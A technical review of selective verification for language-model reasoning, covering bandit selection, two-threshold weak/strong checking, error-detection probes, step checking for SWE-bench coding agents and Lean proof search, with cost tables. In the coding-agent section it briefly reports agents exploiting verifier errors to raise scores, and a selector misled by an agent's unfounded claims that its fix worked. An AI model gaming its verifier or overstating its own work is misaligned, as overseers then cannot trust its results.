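### Checking finished solutions until the best are clear

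Selective checking can also help after the generator has finished. A verifier that critiques every step uses many tokens, even if it only has to choose among complete solutions. In the bakery example, critiquing all 20 steps at 300 tokens each takes 6,000 tokens, compared with 800 for writing the four solutions. *GICA*, by Amiri, V and colleagues, reduces the number of critiques by treating the choice among solutions as a bandit problem.

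The name comes from slot machines. A player faces several machines, or arms, with unknown average payouts and wants to find the best ones in as few pulls as possible. Here each solution is an arm, and a verifier call on one of its steps is a pull. *GICA* looks for the K best solutions. *Data Efficient Sample Selection for In-Context Learning* (2026) states the goal in its usual form, that the chosen set differs from the true best set with probability at most δ. The user sets δ, and a smaller value requires more calls.

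Methods in this family, called gap-index bandits, keep an estimate and a margin of error for every arm. They compare the arms that are hardest to separate, pull one of them to reduce the uncertainty, and stop when no challenger could plausibly belong among the best. Suppose the system wants the single best bakery solution and has made ten calls, four on sample A and two on each of the others:

| Sample | Estimate after ten calls | Plausible range | Plausible range after one more call |
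|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.84 to 0.96 | 0.84 to 0.96 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.10 to 0.50 | 0.10 to 0.50 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.50 to 0.90 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| D | 0.68 | 0.48 to 0.88 | 0.35 to 0.65 |

Sample B can no longer be the best, so further calls on it would be wasted. C still could be, since the top of its range is above the bottom of A's, so the system checks step 4 of C. The verifier finds the missing half price there, and C's range falls below A's. In an ordinary bandit, D could still be the best and would need its own call. *GICA* shares information between related steps, and D's step 4 is almost identical to C's, so the same verdict lowers the estimates for both. The system can stop after 11 calls instead of 20. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why sharing helps most when many samples take the same approach.

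Amiri and colleagues proved that their method finds the right set at the chosen confidence and derived a bound on the number of calls it needs. They tested it on three mathematics datasets with two generators and two verifiers that write out their reasoning. It matched the accuracy of checking every step, with 4.6 times fewer verifier calls and 4.5 times less running time than competing bandit methods. The two ratios are nearly equal, which suggests that verifier calls took up most of the running time.

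The 4.6-fold reduction is relative to other bandit methods, not to checking every step. The guarantee also covers only agreement with the verifier. If the verifier would rate C, which is wrong, highest after checking all 20 steps, the method reliably finds C with fewer calls.

Writing one critique of each complete bakery solution would take 1,200 tokens in total, compared with 3,300 for the 11 step critiques. In the tests from *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, a verifier that wrote critiques of whole solutions chose among them at least as well as one that went step by step. A bandit over steps is worth using only where critiquing steps separately leads to better choices than critiquing whole solutions.

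Choosing the next call also takes computation, because the system has to compare many pairs of arms. *Sample Efficient Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning* (2025) measured this overhead in selecting examples for a prompt. Its method compared fewer arms per round and ran about 5.6 times faster than one earlier gap-index method and 12 times faster than another. The overhead is trivial with four solutions but grows when the arms are combinations of many items.

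### Two thresholds on a cheap score

Sometimes a solution or step must be checked by a person, a laboratory test or a long program run, and a language model can do a quick check first. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) study when the quick check, which they call weak verification, is enough. They call the more demanding check strong verification and treat its result as the truth. The weak verifier gives each step or solution a score from 0 to 1. The system then accepts it, rejects it, or runs the strong check and follows the result.

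They prove that if the score is calibrated, the best policy needs only two thresholds. A calibrated score of 0.7, for example, means that 70% of the steps with that score are correct. The system rejects steps that score below the lower threshold, accepts those above the upper one, and runs the strong check on those in between.

The thresholds depend on how serious mistakes are. Let a be the loss from accepting a wrong step and b the loss from rejecting a correct one, both measured in units of one strong check. For a step with score w, the expected loss is a(1 − w) from accepting, bw from rejecting, and 1 from checking. The system should therefore check when w lies between 1/b and 1 − 1/a.

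Suppose a wrong acceptance costs as much as ten strong checks and a wrong rejection as much as four. The thresholds are then 0.25 and 0.90:

| Weak score | Expected cost of accepting | Expected cost of rejecting | Cost of checking | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.2 | 3.92 | 1 | Accept |
| 0.60 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 1 | Check |
| 0.05 | 9.5 | 0.2 | 1 | Reject |

The last row shows that a step can be very likely wrong and still not worth checking. The check is useful when its verdict could change the decision, and here the system would almost certainly reject the step anyway. If each kind of mistake is a smaller loss than the effort of two strong checks, the strong check is not worth running at any score.

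Suppose that out of 100 steps, 60 score 0.98, 20 score 0.60 and 20 score 0.05. The system accepts the first 60, checks the next 20 and rejects the last 20. The expected loss is 12 from wrong acceptances, 20 from checks and 4 from wrong rejections. The total is 36, compared with 100 for checking every step. About 72 of the steps are correct, so a weak verifier that gave every step the score 0.718 would be perfectly calibrated, but the system would then have to check all 100. To reduce checking, the scores have to be sharp as well as calibrated, meaning that most of them lie close to 0 or 1.

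Like the theorem, this calculation leaves out the effort of computing the weak score. If a weak check takes c times the effort of a strong one, the total is equivalent to 36 + 100c strong checks, so the policy still saves effort if c is below 0.64. Wrong acceptances also accumulate over a chain of steps. The system in the example accepts 72 steps, of which 1.2 are wrong on average, and at that rate about 15% of ten-step solutions would contain an accepted mistake.

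### Setting the thresholds without calibration

Real scores are rarely calibrated, so Kiyani and colleagues also give an algorithm that adjusts the thresholds as it runs. The user sets a target for each error rate, such as accepting at most 5% of wrong steps. When a strong check finds a wrong step, the algorithm raises the upper threshold by a relatively large amount if the step scored above it, and lowers the threshold slightly if the step scored below it. These adjustments balance when about 5% of wrong steps score above the threshold.

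The algorithm can't learn from steps it never checks, so it also sends a small random share of the clear cases to the strong verifier. Each audit counts for more in the adjustment, to make up for similar steps that went unchecked. Without audits, the system could keep accepting wrong steps indefinitely without detecting the errors.

The guarantee holds for any sequence of problems and any weak verifier, but only up to a margin that shrinks slowly as the number of wrong steps grows. If the system audits 10% of the clear cases and uses an adjustment step size of 0.05, the margin at 95% confidence is about 35 percentage points after 1,000 wrong steps and 3 points after 100,000. Error rates in the experiments were much closer to the targets. With both targets at 5%, the final rates on the mathematics problems were between 4.3% and 5.3%. The guarantee does not limit the number of strong checks.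 It also applies only to the average error rate over all decisions, so errors can be much more frequent on one kind of problem.

Kiyani and colleagues tested step checking on 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini proposed one digit at a time, a DeepSeek model scored each move, and a program with access to the solution did the strong check. For comparison, the last column of the table gives the calculated accuracy of a system that uses the strong-only method on a random share of the puzzles and the weak-only method on the rest, with the same average number of strong checks.

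| Method | Strong checks per puzzle | Weak checks per puzzle | Accuracy | Random mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong only | 5.32 | – | 44.2% | – |
| Both error targets 1% | 2.87 | 5.19 | 43.1% | 39.3% |
| Both error targets 5% | 2.06 | 5.22 | 42.1% | 37.7% |
| Both error targets 10% | 1.24 | 5.18 | 39.0% | 36.1% |
| Both error targets 30% | 0.68 | 4.84 | 34.5% | 35.0% |
| Weak only | 0 | 6.00 | 33.6% | – |

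At the 1% target, the system made 46% fewer strong checks and lost 1.1 points of accuracy. It was 3.8 points better than the random mix, so the weak score helped the system choose which moves to check. That advantage disappeared at the 30% target.

The weak check in this experiment was a call to a large language model, while the strong check only compared a digit with the known solution. The selective method therefore used far more computation than running the strong check on every move. The Sudoku program stands in for a check that would take much more effort in practice. At the 1% target, the system replaced 2.45 strong checks with 5.19 weak ones, so in practice it would save effort only if a weak check took less than 47% as much effort as a strong one.

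Mathematics was harder for the weak verifier. In this test, the system judged complete solutions, and GPT-4o did the strong checks by comparing answers with the known ones. On the hardest level of MATH, selective checking reached 60% accuracy with 2 strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% for 2.8 checks. Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the number of strong checks, as it would with a random mix. The weak verifier scored a correct solution above a wrong one 74% of the time at this level and 88% of the time on easy problems, so it was less useful on the hard problems, where the generator most needed checking.

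*Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* gives a related result for complete solutions. Its method ranks samples by a score that is easy to compute, sends the top ones to a verifier that takes more effort to run, and increases the number of samples and the number verified in rounds. If higher-scoring solutions are never less likely to pass, a weaker condition than calibration, the method's expected effort is within a constant factor of the best possible policy's, even when the distribution of scores isn't known in advance. The paper also proves that some assumption about how scores relate to correctness is necessary.

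### Which signals find wrong steps, and what they cost

All of these methods depend on a signal that distinguishes doubtful steps from safe ones. In *ReProbe*, Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) compared many candidate signals on steps written by Qwen3-8B. They measured average precision, roughly the share of flagged steps that are wrong, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds. Flagging steps at random gives an average precision equal to the overall share of wrong steps.

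| Signal | Mathematics, three sets | Planning and general knowledge, five sets | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.9% | 36.8% | none |
| The model's own verdict on its step | 13.2% | 40.4% | a short extra call |
| Token probabilities | 17.4% | 41.8% | almost none |
| Disagreement in meaning between samples | 18.2% | 40.9% | extra samples |
| PRM, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.1% | 42.6% | reading all the text |
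| PRM, 7 billion parameters | 51.4% | 59.5% | reading all the text |
| Probe on the generator's hidden states | 49.8% | 66.7% | under 10 million parameters |

Signals that need no training are of little use for choosing which steps to check in mathematics. A step flagged by its token probabilities was wrong about 1.3 times as often as a random step. The model's own verdict was hardly better than chance, consistent with Theron's finding that stated confidence stays high at the first wrong step. *Guided by Gut*, by Ghasemabadi, Mills and colleagues, also uses the model's own confidence to guide search without a verifier, but only after reinforcement learning has made that confidence more reliable.

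The probe performs best among the signals that need little computation. It reads the generator's hidden states, as Li and Zhu's small verifier does, but scores each step. It nearly matched the 7-billion-parameter PRM in mathematics and outperformed it on the other problems. Assuming two operations per parameter for each token, the probe adds about 0.1% to the computation of an 8-billion-parameter generator, while the PRM adds nearly 90%. The generator can label the training steps if it is given the correct answers. When a larger model labelled them instead, labelling cost about $200, and training took four GPU-hours. Ni and colleagues used another language model to mark the test steps, and it agreed with human labels 95% of the time in mathematics and about 90% elsewhere. A developer has to train a separate probe for each generator and needs access to the generator's internal states.

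If the probe finds wrong steps as well as a PRM does, a system gains little by using it to decide when to call that PRM, unless their errors differ. The system could use the probe alone at every step. Selecting steps makes more sense when the next check is much more reliable but takes much more effort, such as a long written critique, a formal proof or a human review. The system can then use the probe's score to set the two thresholds, and reserve the more demanding check for doubtful steps where the result would still affect which solution it returns.

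## Trials on coding agents

A step in a mathematical solution is only text, so a system can discard it and write another. A coding agent's step is an action, such as opening a file, editing code or running tests. The agent carries out the action, reads the result and chooses the next one. A complete solution takes perhaps dozens of actions and ends when the agent submits a patch, a set of changes to the code.

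Many coding agents work in Docker containers, isolated environments that behave like separate computers. Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues (2025) explain in *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* that software can't reliably save and restore a container's exact state, partly because the agent may have started background processes. Repeating the earlier actions in a new container is slow and may lead to a different state. These problems make it difficult to continue one partial run in several ways, as beam search does. A system can still compare several proposed actions before carrying one out, or make several complete runs in separate containers and pick the best.

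The model also rereads the run's history before each action. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, a 46-step run ends with a history of 46,000 tokens, but the model reads about 1.1 million tokens in total. The first ten steps account for 5% of that reading and the last ten for 38%. Providers charge less for cached text, but they still charge for it at every step. A second complete run repeats all of this reading.

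### The cost of whole runs and single actions

*SWE-VERIFIER* gives cost formulas for checking whole runs, every step or selected steps. Let x be what an ordinary run costs in reading and y what it costs in writing, so the run costs x + y. Making n complete runs and choosing one costs

n(x + y) + C<sub>out</sub>,

where C<sub>out</sub> is the cost of judging the finished runs. Checking a share c of the steps, with n proposed actions at each, costs

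(1 − z) × {x[1 + αc(n − 1)] + y[1 + c(n − 1)] + c(x + βy)} + C<sub>gate</sub>.

The first two terms in the braces cover reading the history and writing the proposals. Generating the extra proposals requires rereading stored text, at a fraction α of the normal price. The third term covers the verifier's reading and writing, where β is the cost of its writing relative to the agent's. C<sub>gate</sub> is the cost of deciding which steps to check, and is zero if the system checks every step. Better actions may also shorten the run by a fraction z.

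Suppose a run costs $5, of which $4 is for reading and $1 for writing. With three proposals per checked step, α = 0.2 and β = 2, and leaving out the gate, the formulas give:

| Method | Reading | Writing | Verifier | Total | Shortening needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run, no checking | $4.00 | $1.00 | – | $5.00 | – |
| Three complete runs | $12.00 | $3.00 | extra | over $15.00 | – |
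| Every step, agent's model as verifier | $5.60 | $3.00 | $6.00 | $14.60 | 66% |
| Every step, free verifier | $5.60 | $3.00 | $0 | $8.60 | 42% |
| 15% of steps, agent's model as verifier | $4.24 | $1.30 | $0.90 | $6.44 | 22% |
| 5% of steps, agent's model as verifier | $4.08 | $1.10 | $0.30 | $5.48 | 9% |

A run in which the agent's own model checks every step uses nearly as much compute as three complete runs without checks. Checking would make up for the extra compute only if it shortened the run by about two thirds. In the paper's main experiments, it shortened runs by at most 17% with one agent and 19% with the other.

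The measured costs were higher than the formula predicts. Checking every step with a small verifier shortened runs by 14% but cost 2.26 times as much as no checking, even with the verifier counted as free. At that price per step, runs would have to be 62% shorter to break even, not 42% as the formula predicts. One likely reason is that the formula applies the cache discount only to the extra proposals, while an unchecked agent also rereads its mostly cached history at the discounted price.

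### A small verifier that compares few actions

The selective method in *SWE-VERIFIER* uses one 4-billion-parameter model as its verifier. The verifier first scores the action the agent proposes. If the score is above a threshold, the agent carries out the action. If not, the agent proposes alternatives, the same verifier scores them all, and the agent carries out the one with the highest score.

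To train the verifier, the researchers collected 500 successful runs by Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. At each step they sampled five possible actions from stronger and weaker models, removed near-duplicates and carried out the rest to get their results. GPT-5.6 then scored the actions with access to those results, and the small verifier learned to predict the scores without them. The most accurate version writes a checklist for the proposed action in one call and scores the action against the checklist in a second.

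The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source software projects, in which tests determine whether a patch works. The agents used MiniMax-M2.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, two Chinese models. For whole-run selection, each model judged three of its own runs with the method of Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, which uses fine-grained scores, repeated judgements and separate criteria. Costs are multiples of one unchecked run, and the figures after ± show the spread between repetitions:

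| Method | MiniMax: solved | Cost | DeepSeek: solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 75.47% ± 1.40 | 1.00 | 72.60% ± 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Choose among three runs | 75.85% ± 0.87 | 3.50 | 74.30% ± 0.58 | 4.19 |
| Every step, agent's model as verifier | 75.27% ± 1.86 | 3.35 | 72.67% ± 0.90 | 3.99 |
| Every step, untrained small verifier | 76.40% ± 0.69 | 2.26 | 72.53% ± 0.70 | 2.03 |
| Selective, untrained small verifier | 76.93% ± 1.21 | 1.20 | 73.60% ± 0.35 | 1.17 |
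| Selective, trained small verifier | 77.20% ± 0.87 | 1.09 | 74.27% ± 1.01 | 1.13 |
| Perfect choice among three runs | 82.20% | 3.00 | 80.60% | 3.00 |

The trained verifier requested alternatives at 3.43% of steps with MiniMax and 3.59% with DeepSeek, or about 1.5 times per run. With DeepSeek, choosing among whole runs was just as accurate as this step-level checking but cost nearly four times as much. With MiniMax, it cost more and was less accurate.

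The last row shows that whole-run selection was weak because the models chose poorly among their own runs. With MiniMax, a perfect selector would have gained 6.7 points over a single run, but the model gained only 0.4 points when it judged its own runs. DeepSeek gained 1.7 of a possible 8.0 points. A selector that achieved half the possible gain with MiniMax would have solved 78.8%, more than the selective method, though still at three times the cost or more.

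### How much of the gain could be chance

Out of 500 tasks, the selective method solved about nine more than the unchecked MiniMax agent. If the spreads are standard deviations over three repetitions, this gain is about 1.8 times its standard error and could be due to chance, while the gain with DeepSeek is about 2.5 times its standard error. Because both agents improved by similar amounts, chance is less likely to explain the two gains together.

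Another weakness of the MiniMax result is that the researchers chose each verifier's threshold using 202 of the 500 test tasks, which may have made the selective results look slightly too good. For DeepSeek, they used one threshold for all versions without tuning it again, so that result is less likely to be inflated.

A simpler trained version requested alternatives at only 0.45% of steps, about once every five runs. Its solve rate was 1.5 points higher than the unchecked agent's, and it cost 5% more. By the formula, so few comparisons should add less than 1% to the cost. Most of the extra cost, and perhaps some of the extra accuracy, probably came from random variation between runs.

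The comparison also counts the small verifier as free because it ran on the researchers' own hardware. The reported 3.43% covers only steps where the agent proposed alternatives, but the verifier scores the agent's action at every step. The most accurate version makes two calls per step. In the $5 example, reading the history twice per step would cost $8 at the agent's prices. If the small model cost a tenth as much per token, that would be $0.80, or 16% of the run's cost, and the total would rise from 1.09 to about 1.25 times the baseline. That is still far below the cost of three runs, but it makes the 1.7-point gain over no checking more expensive.

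The results suggest that the verifier is better at spotting a bad action than at ranking alternatives. On the 202 tuning tasks, the agent solved 68.5% with no checking, 72.3% when the simpler trained version of the verifier triggered comparisons at 0.47% of steps, and 67.2% when that version compared actions at every step. This may be because its training examples came from strong and weak models and differed clearly, while an agent's own proposals may differ only slightly. Accuracy was 73.3% when the small verifier chose which steps to check and MiniMax compared the actions, and 72.0% when the small verifier did both at the same threshold. This fits the case in mathematics for saving a stronger check for doubtful steps, but results on these tasks varied by 2 to 4 points between repetitions.

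### Where in a run to check

Before training the small verifier, the researchers tried simpler rules for when to check. MiniMax judged its own proposals, five at a time. Under one rule, it checked every fifth step. Under each of the others, it checked a single phase, such as exploring the code or closing, when the agent declares the task finished. A separate 27-billion-parameter model identified the phases.

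| Steps checked | Share of steps | Solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| All | 100% | 76.0% | 2.32 |
| Every fifth | 21% | 75.0% | 1.39 |
| Exploring | 41% | 76.0% | 1.68 |
| Fixing | 9% | 76.2% | 1.35 |
| Validating | 33% | 76.4% | 1.97 |
| Closing | 4% | 76.6% | 1.29 |

*SWE-VERIFIER* concludes that it matters which steps the system checks, because closing checks did better than fixed-interval checks while using a fifth as many. The accuracy figures are too noisy to support this. Each checking rule had only one run per task, and the best and worst rules differ by 1.6 points. Judging by the spread measured for the unchecked agent, two runs of the same system would differ by about that much on average. The cost figures also leave out the model that identified the phases.

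Closing checks may still be useful because they could catch mistakes made just before submission, which a check every fifth step might miss. In one task, four runs all repaired a parser for physical units, and the repair worked when the agent tested it. Two of the runs then dropped a necessary file while cleaning up and submitted incomplete patches. However, each closing check is expensive because the history is longest at the end of a run. This may be why checking only 4% of steps raised the cost by 29%.

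The agent did clearly worse in one variant of the pilot, where the researchers told it that a verifier would choose among its proposals and asked it to make them diverse. It solved only 70.2% of tasks with three proposals and 69.2% with five. It also moved from exploring to fixing differently from the unchecked agent, and with three proposals its runs were a third shorter. Asking an agent for alternatives can therefore change how it works, even before the verifier chooses anything.

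### When every-step checking helps

Zainullina and colleagues compared the two approaches with the same verifier, a model of 70 billion parameters trained on 80,000 runs to predict success. At each step, the agent proposed four actions and carried out the one with the highest score. For whole-run selection, the verifier scored the last action of each finished run. The results are for 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified:

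| Method | Qwen-based agent | GPT-4o agent |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 22.8% | 22.0% |
| Best of four actions at every step | 32.4% | 29.2% |
| Best of five runs | 32.3% | 34.0% |
| Best of ten runs | 37.6% | – |
| Both methods, five runs | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Both methods, ten runs | 44.1% | – |

For the Qwen-based agent, checking every step was as accurate as choosing among five runs and probably cost less. In the $5 example, generating four proposals from a single reading of the history costs $8, and a verifier with the same reading costs as the agent adds $4. The $12 total is 2.4 times the baseline, compared with at least five times for five runs. For GPT-4o, choosing among whole runs was more accurate than checking every step; the verifier had not been trained on GPT-4o's runs. Combining the methods worked best for both agents because better actions produced better runs for the verifier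 to choose from.

These agents solved less than a quarter of the tasks on their own, so they had many poor actions to correct. The verifier also had far more training data than most verifiers. Even so, choosing actions by score raised the average scores of failed runs, a sign that the agent was partly exploiting the verifier's errors, as also happens in mathematical search.

A badly trained verifier can waste verification effort. In *SWE-Shepherd*, Dihan and Khan (2026) trained a PRM to predict rewards for actions that looked like progress, such as opening a relevant file or avoiding repetition. Using it at every step shortened runs from 15.2 actions to 12.2, but lowered the share of solved tasks from 57% to 51% and raised the cost from 2.9 to 5.3 cents. With only 100 tasks, the drop in solved tasks could be chance. But the average reward was 0.489 for solved tasks and 0.482 for unsolved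 ones, so the rewards barely distinguished success from failure.

Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, argue for checking every step for a different reason, the time and computation needed to carry out actions. Suppose that, at each step, proposing an action takes p units of time or computation, judging it takes g and carrying it out takes e. Making K complete runs takes K(p + e) per step, plus the final selection. Proposing and judging K actions but carrying out only one takes K(p + g) + e. If runs are equally long, the second method uses less whenever Kg is less than (K − 1)e. With four proposals, judging an action must take less than three quarters as much as carrying it out. That is likely when the action runs a long test suite, but not when it lists a directory.

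*SWE-VERIFIER* includes only the models' tokens in its costs, so it leaves out this saving. Any gain in accuracy still depends on how well the verifier judges unfinished runs. Han and colleagues trained their verifier to rank complete runs against criteria written for each issue, then used it to score unfinished ones.

### Better selectors for complete runs

Selecting among whole runs has produced larger gains when the selector was better than a model judging its own work. *SWE-RM* (2025) distinguishes selectors that execute tests from those that only read and score the run. In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) studied both kinds with a 32-billion-parameter agent that solved 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified in one run. With 26 runs per task, at least one run was correct on 64.4% of tasks.

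The first selector used a second agent to write new tests for each issue. It removed patches that did worse on the project's existing tests, then ranked the rest by how many of the new tests they passed. This selector reached 43.7%. On most tasks, fewer than a fifth of the new tests separated the best correct patches from the best incorrect ones. Many tests failed to reproduce the bug, and others contained bugs. On a small share of tasks, up to 10% of the tests passed incorrect patches and failed correct ones.

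The second selector was a model that estimated the probability that a run was correct. Its accuracy was 42.8% when it read the whole run and 37.6% when it read only the patch, even though the patch alone determines whether the issue is solved. The model was relying heavily on the agent's comments about its own work. In one incorrect run that it accepted, it focused most on passages where the agent said the fix worked.

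Both selectors stopped improving near 43%, much as false acceptances limit best-of-N in mathematics, but they made different mistakes, so Jain and colleagues combined them. The system keeps the patches that the model scores highest, ranks those by tests passed and uses the model's score to break ties. For example, patches A and B might each pass eight tests, with model scores of 0.7 and 0.4, while patch C passes nine but has a score of 0.05. The system would drop C, whose ninth test may be faulty, and pick A over B. This hybrid solved 51.0% of problems, achieving 55% of the gain that a perfect choice among 26 runs would give over a single run.

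Extra verification also helped more than extra coding runs. With 16 coding runs, the hybrid solved 47.6%. Five more coding runs raised this to 48.4%, while five more test-writing runs raised it to 49.3% and usually took less compute. In the mathematics experiments by Singhi and colleagues, by contrast, generating more solutions was the better use of a small budget. But a coding run takes a lot of compute, and one set of tests can check every patch for the same issue.

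*SWE-World* (2026) isolates the selector's effect by comparing three selectors on runs from the same agent. One run solved 55.0% of tasks. When choosing among eight runs, two existing selectors reached 59.4% and 59.6%, while a new one, which writes a predicted test report before giving its verdict, reached 68.2%. Eight runs use at least eight times as much compute as one, so these gains of 13 to 17 points don't contradict the results for selective checking. They show that more compute can raise accuracy much further if the selector is good enough.

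### Judging runs before they finish

Choosing among finished runs means completing every run, including the late steps, which use the most compute because their histories are long. *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this compute by comparing partial runs. The agent starts eight runs and pauses each after 20 steps. A model writes criteria for this group of partial runs, scores them all and picks one for the agent to finish. With a larger compute budget, the agent extends the highest-scoring partial runs in several ways for another 20 steps, and the model judges again.

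The judging model also receives lessons from past tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote these lessons from cases where earlier judgements disagreed with the test results, excluding any from the task being judged. More than half of the retrieved lessons came from other tasks in the same software project, so the method may be less useful on an unfamiliar project.

The table compares early judgement with the best of the selectors that read eight complete runs. It gives the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved and the millions of tokens used per task, including judging:

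| Method | Nemotron 3 Ultra: solved | Tokens | Qwen 3.6 27B: solved | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run at random | 58.6% | 3.15 | 64.5% | 0.64 |
| Best whole-run selector | 63.4% | 25.95 | 69.4% | 5.38 |
| Judged at 20 steps | 64.8% | 3.96 | 68.6% | 1.89 |
| Judged up to 40 steps | 65.2% | 6.28 | 70.2% | 3.99 |
| Judged up to 60 steps | 67.6% | 9.14 | 71.4% | 5.01 |
| Perfect choice among eight runs | 76.2% | 25.19 | 78.6% | 5.11 |

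With Nemotron, a model from Nvidia, starting eight runs and judging them at 20 steps used 26% more tokens than a single run. The increase is small because the model rereads its growing history at each step, so early steps use fewer tokens than later ones. In a 100-step run where every step adds the same amount of text, the first 20 steps account for 4% of the reading, so seven extra starts add about 29%. Qwen's runs are shorter, and the saving is smaller. Judging up to 60 steps used almost as many tokens as eight complete runs.

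Yao and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these results, and the 1.4-point lead over the best whole-run selector at 20 steps is a difference of seven tasks. The token saving with Nemotron is too large to be chance, but it overstates the saving in money if the provider charges less for rereading stored text. Extending one partial run in several ways also requires copying its environment, which Zainullina and colleagues consider unreliable in Docker. Judging once at 20 steps requires no copying because each run already has its own container.

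An early cutoff also gives the verifier less to judge. In a sample of 500 runs by a smaller Qwen model, the agent typically began editing at step 22 and testing its edits at step 28. Before that, the outcome is hard to predict even when we know which files the correct patch changes. The share of those files that a run had opened ranked a successful run above a failed one at most 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Early judgement works at all partly because these agents rarely abandon a wrong explanation of the bug once they adopt it.

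The cutoff has to be the same for every run in a comparison because scores rise with length. Yao and colleagues scored each of 500 Nemotron runs separately, every ten steps. The average score rose from 0.43 at step 10 to 0.85 at step 100, although the runs and their final outcomes were the same. Longer partial runs contain more edits and tests, so they may satisfy more of the criteria whether or not the patch is right. The prediction error, measured by cross-entropy, rose from 0.76 to 3.51. Answering 50% every time would give 0.69, so the scores were poor as probabilities even at step 10.

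At a shared cutoff, this inflation does little harm as long as it affects all the runs about equally. If two runs have true chances of success of 30% and 60% but score 0.70 and 0.80, the system still picks the better one. If the weaker run is judged 40 steps later and scores 0.90, the system picks the wrong one. Inflation also undermines a fixed rule such as "stop any run that scores below 0.5", which would stop promising runs early on and let hopeless ones continue later. So when the search has to compare a longer partial run with the shorter one it grew from, the judging model evaluates both together and assesses whether the extra steps made progress.

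## Reports from systems that write mathematical proofs

Tests can show whether a coding agent's finished patch works, but not whether a half-finished one will. How easily a mathematical proof can be checked depends on how it is written. If it is in a formal language such as Lean, a program can check every step exactly, without a language model. No such program exists for proofs in ordinary prose, and there is often no final answer to compare, so a verifier has to read the argument itself.

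### A three-line proof in Lean

A Lean proof is a series of commands called tactics, each of which changes what remains to be proved. The first problem of the 1959 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is to show that 21n + 4 and 14n + 3 have no common factor for any positive whole number n. The system that Xin, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *BFS-Prover*, describe found a proof with three tactics:

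| Tactic | What it does | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| `apply Nat.isCoprime_iff_coprime.mp` | Restates the claim for integers | Show that the two integers are coprime |
| `simp [IsCoprime, h0]` | Unfolds the definition of "coprime" | Find integers a and b with a(21n + 4) + b(14n + 3) = 1 |
| `refine' <-2, 3, by ring>` | Supplies a = −2 and b = 3 and checks the algebra | Nothing |

Tactic-by-tactic search is a form of step-guided search. The language model is given the current goal and proposes several next tactics. Lean runs each one, rejects those that fail and returns the new goal for each of the others. The search then picks a goal to work on and repeats the process. Whole-proof generation is best-of-N with an exact verifier. The model writes all three lines at once and Lean checks the result. If the proof fails, the model writes another.

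A valid step can lead to a goal that cannot be proved, so even an exact step checker does not guarantee that step-guided search works better. Suppose that in the last line the model supplies only a = 1 and leaves b for later. Lean accepts this, and the new goal is to find an integer b with (21n + 4) + b(14n + 3) = 1. That requires b = −(21n + 3)/(14n + 3), which lies strictly between −1.5 and −1 for every positive n, so no such integer exists. Lean may accept many more tactics after this step, but none can finish the proof.

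Lean therefore checks whether a step is correct, but not whether it is useful. The perfect process verifier of Botta and colleagues would have rejected a = 1, so their exponential savings don't necessarily apply to Lean. Xin and colleagues say progress on a proof is hard to assess partly because a failing attempt can go on forever, whereas a game of chess ends in a win, a loss or a draw.

The search needs another signal to choose among valid steps. *HunyuanProver* (2024) uses a trained critic to score the goals that Lean's checks leave open. BFS-Prover uses only the probabilities that the generator assigns to tactics. It adds up their logarithms along a path and divides by L<sup>α</sup>, where L is the number of tactics on the path and α is between 0 and 1. For example, a path with one tactic of probability 0.3 has a total of −1.20, and a path with four tactics of probability 0.6 each has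 −2.04. With α = 0, the short path ranks higher. With α = 0.5, the long path's score becomes −1.02 and it ranks first. A higher α corrects a bias against long proofs, but the search can still follow a dead end if the generator gives its tactics high probabilities.

### Comparisons at stated budgets

The closest comparison comes from Xin, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5*, who used one 7-billion-parameter model for both whole-proof generation and a tree search. In their search, the model still writes a proof through to the end. Lean finds the first error, and the system keeps the tactics before it as points from which the model can continue. The table shows results on miniF2F, a set of 244 mostly high-school problems:

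| Times the model writes, per problem | Whole proofs | Tree search |
|---|---|---|
| 3,200 | 54.9% | 55.0% |
| 25,600 | 58.4% | 59.6% |
| 102,400 | 60.2% | 62.7% |

The two methods performed about the same at the smallest budget, but the search solved six more problems at the largest. A short continuation counts the same as a complete proof toward the budget, so the search may have written less text.

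Stopping at errors accounted for only part of the search's advantage. Accuracy at the largest budget fell to 61.1% when the researchers no longer showed the model Lean's current goal, and to the same level when they instead removed a reward for reaching goals new to the search. That reward encourages variety but doesn't estimate progress. The paper leaves a critic for partial proofs to future work.

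A test of the same model with single-tactic search gave a very different result. In *FormalMATH*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025) found that the model solved 4.9% of 425 problems with 3,200 proposed tactics per problem, and 17.4% with 102,400. It solved 48.0% with only 32 whole proofs per problem. However, the researchers had chosen the problems so that this model could solve about half of them within a limited number of whole proofs, which largely fixed the 48.0% in advance. The model had also been trained to complete proofs, not to propose one tactic at a time.

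BFS-Prover, whose training did use single tactics, solved 27.1% of the same problems with 3,200 proposals and 45.9% with 102,400. On the full set of 5,560 problems, where the selection bias doesn't arise, it solved 11.1% with 3,200 proposals, while Kimina-Prover, a whole-proof model built on the same base model, solved 16.5% with 32 proofs. The developers trained the two models differently, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the search either.

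*LeanTree* (2025) helps explain why the results differ. With Llemma-7B, an older mathematics model, writing one tactic at a time was worse than writing the whole proof at once when the model couldn't see Lean's current goal, but better when it could. The benefit came from the information Lean returned, since being limited to one tactic at a time was a handicap in itself.

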